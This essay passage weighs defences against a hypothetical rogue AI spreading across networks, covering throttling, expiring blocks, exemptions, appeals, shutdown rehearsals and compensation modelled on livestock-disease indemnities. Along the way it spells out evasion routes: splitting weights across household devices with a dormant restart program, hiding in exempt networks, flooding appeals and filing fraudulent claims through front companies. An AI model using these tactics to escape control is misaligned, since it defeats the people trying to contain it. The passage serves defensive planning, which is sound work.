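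A rogue AI could spread with few connections, but it might have to move a very large file. A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 54 gigabytes. A connection of 100 megabits per second can upload that in 72 minutes. If internet providers limited each household to 5 gigabytes of uploads a day, the same upload would take 11 days. Most households would hardly notice the limit, except those that back up videos.

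Throttling works best while there are few copies. A single copy could not get around the limit, but eleven infected machines could transfer the model file in a day by each sending a piece. Throttling would also fail if a copy could download the model from a public site.

### Blocks that expire

When a block expires automatically, a wrongly blocked customer gets service back without having to discover the block or complain. Under Italy's Piracy Shield, site owners had to do both, and blocks often lasted for months.

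If defenders block 10,000 addresses for a week and spend ten minutes checking each one before renewing its block, they need about 42 full-time staff. Without real checks, renewal can become a formality. A US national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have kept renewing the one declared over Iran in 1979.

A copy could also wait for a block to end. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that splits its weights among household devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When the authorities relax their measures, the program restarts the model. Gruetzemacher therefore wants each measure against a hostile AI to stay in place until officials verify that the threat is gone.

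That conflicts with automatic expiry. The conflict is mild when the measure blocks a single address, because defenders can block it again within minutes. It is serious for a national network shutdown, where lifting the shutdown too early could undo all the work and keeping it indefinitely could ruin the country. Officials could reconnect one region at a time, in an unpredictable order, and watch for copies of the AI before reconnecting the next.

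### Exemptions for essential services

Exemptions from drastic measures need to be prepared in advance. After the London bombings of 7 July 2005, police had the mobile network O2 restrict service near Aldgate to phones registered for emergency use. Hundreds of thousands of other calls failed, and emergency workers whose phones weren't registered were cut off along with the public.

Exempt networks are also good hiding places for a rogue AI. If 1,000 organisations are exempt and each has a 0.5% chance of hosting a hidden copy, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. Exempting particular connections is therefore safer than exempting whole organisations. A hospital could keep its links to its laboratory, pharmacy and ambulance dispatcher and lose the rest. A copy inside the hospital could rent a server only by getting out through one of those three links.

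### Fast appeals to a human

Existing appeals processes have often failed people who did nothing wrong. A better system would freeze an account without deleting anything, let its owner export data, and guarantee that a person decides any appeal within a day.

A rogue population could flood this system with appeals. Platforms could discourage this by requiring a refundable $20 deposit for each appeal. Ten million appeals would then tie up $200 million, nearly twice what 10,000 copies would spend in a year at $30 a day each. Some innocent users could not afford the deposit, so platforms could also let people appeal for free in person, perhaps at a post office. A rogue AI might hire people to go, but it would need to send someone for every account, and investigators could question the people it hired.

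### Fallbacks and rehearsals

Many of Fable's users lost little in the June shutdown because they could fall back on an older model. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) argues that organisations need a plan for such shutdowns. It also describes two more bills introduced in Congress in September, the AI Emergency Button Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the US standards agency, NIST, develop standards for controlling AI agents.

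Switching to a second provider may work for one company but fail if everyone tries it. Suppose two equally large providers each use 70% of their capacity. If one shuts down, the other can take on only 43% of the displaced work. Switching to an earlier model from the same developer avoids this shortage, because it can run on the computers the disabled model was using. But the earlier model may share the fault that caused the shutdown, and rogue copies using a paid service could switch to it as easily as customers could.

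Rehearsals would show which fallbacks work. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, planned to stop accepting passwords from automated programs in November 2020. Before then, it rejected these passwords for short periods on announced days so that the programs' owners could find out what would break. An AI developer could turn off a model for one hour every three months. If 10 million users each get $2 of value from the model a day, this would cost them at most $3.3 million a year. If the practice let them recover 80% of the model's value during a real week-long shutdown, instead of 60%, it would save them $28 million. The rehearsals would then be worthwhile if such a shutdown happened at least once every eight years.

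A rehearsal would also give officials some of the cost estimates that participants in RAND's exercise lacked. But a rogue AI could watch it to learn which systems stay on. Testing each part of the plan separately would reveal less to it.

### What payments to farmers show about compensation

Defenders would find hidden copies sooner if the owners of infected machines reported them. Governments have long paid farmers for diseased animals partly to encourage reporting, and the results show that the size, speed and conditions of the payment all matter.

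Scrapie is a fatal brain disease of sheep that is hard to recognise early. The United States paid farmers for infected sheep from 1952 to 1992. Kuchler and Hamm (2000), in *Animal disease incidence and indemnity eradication programs*, found that when the payment rose by 1% relative to the price of lambs, confirmed cases rose by about 1.75%. The increase was slightly smaller, about 1.55%, in years when reporting one sick sheep could condemn the whole flock. In 1993, when farmers knew that payments were about to end, confirmed cases more than doubled.

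Kuchler and Hamm attribute the extra cases to farmers looking harder, since farmers could hardly have caused scrapie on purpose when even scientists did not know how it spread. If they are right, low payments had left infected sheep in the flocks. They estimate that raising payments by 10% would bring in about 18% more cases and increase the total bill by 30%. But the government changed its rates only a few times in 41 years, so other changes may explain part of the effect.

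Vietnam's response to African swine fever in 2019 shows how low and late compensation can encourage farmers to hide disease. Nguyen-Thi, Pham-Thi-Ngoc and colleagues (2021) report in *An Assessment of the Economic Impacts of the 2019 African Swine Fever* that the government first offered $1.64 per kilogram for pigs that had recently sold for $1.94 to $2.41. In March it promised 80% of the local market price for most pigs, but it could not afford this and cut the rate to $1.09 in June. Hung Yen province had estimated losses of $20.4 million but a reserve fund of only $4.34 million. Two farmers there said they would try to sell suspect pigs cheaply before anyone confirmed the disease.

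Even fairly generous compensation can fail if it is paid late. Poultry farmers interviewed for *The Perceived Value of Passive Animal Health Surveillance* had waited from several months to over a year for payment, while many had to repay feed loans within two to four months. If a farmer borrows at 3% a month, a promise of 80% of an animal's value in a year is worth only 56% today, so the farmer would do better to sell the animal now for 60%.

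Such sales can spread disease. *Small-scale pig farmers' behavior, silent release of African swine fever virus* used simulations and found a high probability that emergency sales by small farms would release infected pigs. *Farmer and Consumer Responses to African Swine Fever Outbreaks* surveyed 920 Chinese farmers and found that average sales rose from 11.6 pigs per household to 13.4 in the outbreak year, which is consistent with a rush to sell. It also infers that outbreaks were underreported, because 45% of villages but only 16% of households had them. This is weak evidence, since an outbreak can easily spare most households in a village.

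Money doesn't remove every reason for not reporting. *A stochastic simulation model of African swine fever transmission* also lists farmers' fear of losing all their pigs and damaging their reputation. *Understanding the knowledge, attitudes, and practices of stakeholders* suggests that farmers in the Philippines may keep quiet because officials cull healthy pigs within a set radius of a case. A cloud company might likewise hide a rogue AI copy if reporting it would get the whole building shut down or frighten customers.

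People who expect full compensation, however, have less reason to take precautions. When bird flu struck American farms in 2014 and 2015, the government's animal health service, APHIS, at first paid owners in full whether or not they had a plan to keep the virus out. Later it required a plan, and then an audit of the paperwork. The Federal Register's *Payment of Indemnity and Compensation for Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2024) reports that 67 commercial farms still caught the virus at least twice in the outbreak that began in 2022, and that APHIS paid about $227 million to farms infected more than once.

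Even a careful farm can be infected repeatedly if it lies near wetlands full of wild birds. But APHIS concluded that paper audits did not show what farmers actually did. Infected farms above a certain size must now pass an inspection, normally in person, before they restock, and a video inspection every six months. Otherwise, they lose their right to compensation for a later infection. Infected farms that had volunteered for audits had no new infections for 180 days, though the volunteers may have been unusually careful.

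Gramig, Horan and Wolf (2008), in *Livestock Disease Indemnity Design When Moral Hazard is Followed by Adverse Selection*, argue that a single payment can't reliably encourage both precautions and reporting. They would use the payment to reward precautions and a fine to punish concealment. In a simplified version, suppose that reporting a hacked server costs a company *u* after compensation, and that investigators would otherwise find the copy with probability *q*. Reporting is then cheaper than hiding the copy if

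fine > *u* × (1 − *q*) / *q*

If the company would lose $4,000 by reporting and has a 10% chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed $36,000. Raising compensation so that the company loses only $1,000 cuts the necessary fine to $9,000. Many owners would not know about the copy, so the fine should apply only to those who did.

Gramig and colleagues would also pay less when a larger share of a herd is infected, because that suggests poor precautions. They admit that this works badly for very contagious diseases, which also infect the herds of careful farmers. Reducing a company's payment would be equally unfair if a rogue AI broke in through a flaw nobody knew about. Under a simpler rule, Belgium and the Netherlands pay nothing for animals that are already dead, so farmers lose money by waiting to report disease. A similar rule for computers could reduce the payment for each day an owner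 ignored a warning.

### Who would pay cloud customers and account holders

A user whom a platform suspends by mistake has no copy of the AI to report and may have taken every precaution, so there is little reason to compensate them for less than their full loss. The platform should usually pay, because it chose the detector and could improve it. But if the government ordered the suspensions, making the platform pay for a public benefit would encourage it to suspend too few accounts.

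Cloud customers are harder to compensate because their losses can far exceed what they pay. Their contracts commonly offer only credits against bills and exclude events outside the provider's control. A shop that pays $1,000 a month for servers and loses $50,000 in sales might get a $1,000 credit or nothing.

Insurance could cover some of the losses from drastic measures. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that more generous cover weakens AI developers' incentive to be careful, but insurers can respond by charging riskier customers more, monitoring them and leaving them with part of each loss. But a large shutdown would produce claims from thousands of customers at once, and insurers may refuse to cover that. *Negotiating security and resilience* reports that many insurers stopped covering bird flu in Britain as outbreaks became more frequent and severe.

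A levy could build up a compensation fund in advance. One person interviewed by Nguyen-Thi and colleagues suggested $1 per pig, to be managed by a farmers' association. If cloud companies took in $400 billion a year, a 0.1% levy would raise $400 million a year. That could compensate the 200 tenants of one closed data centre for 40 days, at a total of $10 million a day. It would cover only about six hours of a national internet shutdown in the United States, even at the lower estimate of $1.6 billion a day. Only a government could pay for the largest measures, and it would need to avoid Vietnam's mistake of promising more than it could afford.

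Setting compensation amounts in advance would speed up payment. APHIS's *Producer Indemnity and Compensation* includes a table of standard values for animals, and a government could publish similar values for losing a server or an email account for a day. APHIS also pays up to 75% of the cost of fixing the most serious weaknesses in poultry farms' defences against disease. A government could similarly help households replace insecure television boxes, which might cost less than compensating them later.

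Compensation fraud would be a bigger problem than it was with scrapie, because infecting an old laptop on purpose is much easier than giving a sheep the disease. Rogue AI copies could also file claims through front companies. Governments could pay a small amount within days and the rest after checking the claim. They could also keep the payment for an infected machine below its resale value.

### A scheme of three severity classes

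Gruetzemacher offers a fuller design for graduated response, which matches measures to the severity of an incident. It also separates hostile AI from accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to supervise:

| Class | Measures against a hostile AI | Measures against an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using AI against it | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints |
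| 1 | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying it computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Shutdowns and disconnections across several countries |

Class 0 can include closing a single data centre. Gruetzemacher expects that few incidents would require closing only two or three, so the next step could be very large. Officials would act deliberately against a hostile AI, with each step needing more senior approval, while many of the measures against accidents would be automatic "circuit breakers".

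Stock exchanges already use circuit breakers. American exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls by 7%, a drop everyone can see immediately. No comparable number exists for rogue AI. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the scheme and acknowledges that the boundaries between its classes are unclear.

Under Gruetzemacher's trigger, officials act once the damage is about equal to what the measure itself would cause. If they count only past damage, they will act late against a growing population of rogue AIs. When total damage doubles every ten days, an official who waits for $10 billion in losses before ordering a $10 billion shutdown faces another $10 billion in losses within the next ten days. If she can see only a tenth of the damage, she will act another 33 days later. But if the attack is already over, following the trigger would lead her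 to order a shutdown that prevents nothing.

Forecast damage, given as a range to show the uncertainty, would be a better basis. That could work for Class 0, where mistakes do relatively little harm, and for the narrower measures in Class 1, if investigators could estimate the growth rate.

Comparing expected deaths would not work for Class 2, in which officials accept catastrophic collateral damage to prevent humanity from losing control permanently. Suppose an automatic Class 2 trigger had a one-in-1,000 chance each year of going off by mistake and killing 10 million people, an average of 10,000 deaths a year. If permanent loss of control counts as 8 billion deaths, the trigger is worthwhile as long as it lowers the annual chance of that outcome by at least one in 800,000. Nobody can estimate such a small change, so the calculation could justify almost any answer.

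Gruetzemacher considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for Class 2 because of false alarms, and would require approval at the highest political level. But Gruetzemacher also suggests that a shutdown might have to proceed by default if nobody could reach the people who control the infrastructure. A rogue AI or a severe solar storm could then trigger a catastrophic shutdown by cutting communications.

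### Whether safeguards cost too much time

The main objection to safeguards for innocent people is that each one delays the defenders or leaves the AI somewhere to hide. A short delay does much less harm than a hiding place. If the number of AI copies doubles every three days, a 12-hour review lets it grow by about 12%. If defenders remove every copy except the 2% on exempt networks, the number is back to its old level in 17 days. It therefore makes sense to accept a short review but to search exempt networks thoroughly, for example by disconnecting one hospital at a time while others take its emergency patients.

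Some safeguards don't slow the defenders down. Appeals, for example, come only after the platform has frozen an account. Before a crisis, legislators can write expiry dates into the law, companies can test their fallbacks, and officials can register essential connections, publish compensation rates and hire reviewers. During a crisis, officials would still have to decide whether the threat was real and which blocks to renew.

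Preparation has its own risks. Officials would have to keep a register of exempt connections up to date and guard it closely, because a rogue AI could use it as a list of targets. Gruetzemacher argues that reserves of food, medicine and backup power would make leaders more willing to order a necessary shutdown, because fewer people would suffer. The reserves might also make leaders more willing to order an unnecessary one, much as a farmer who expects full compensation may take fewer precautions.
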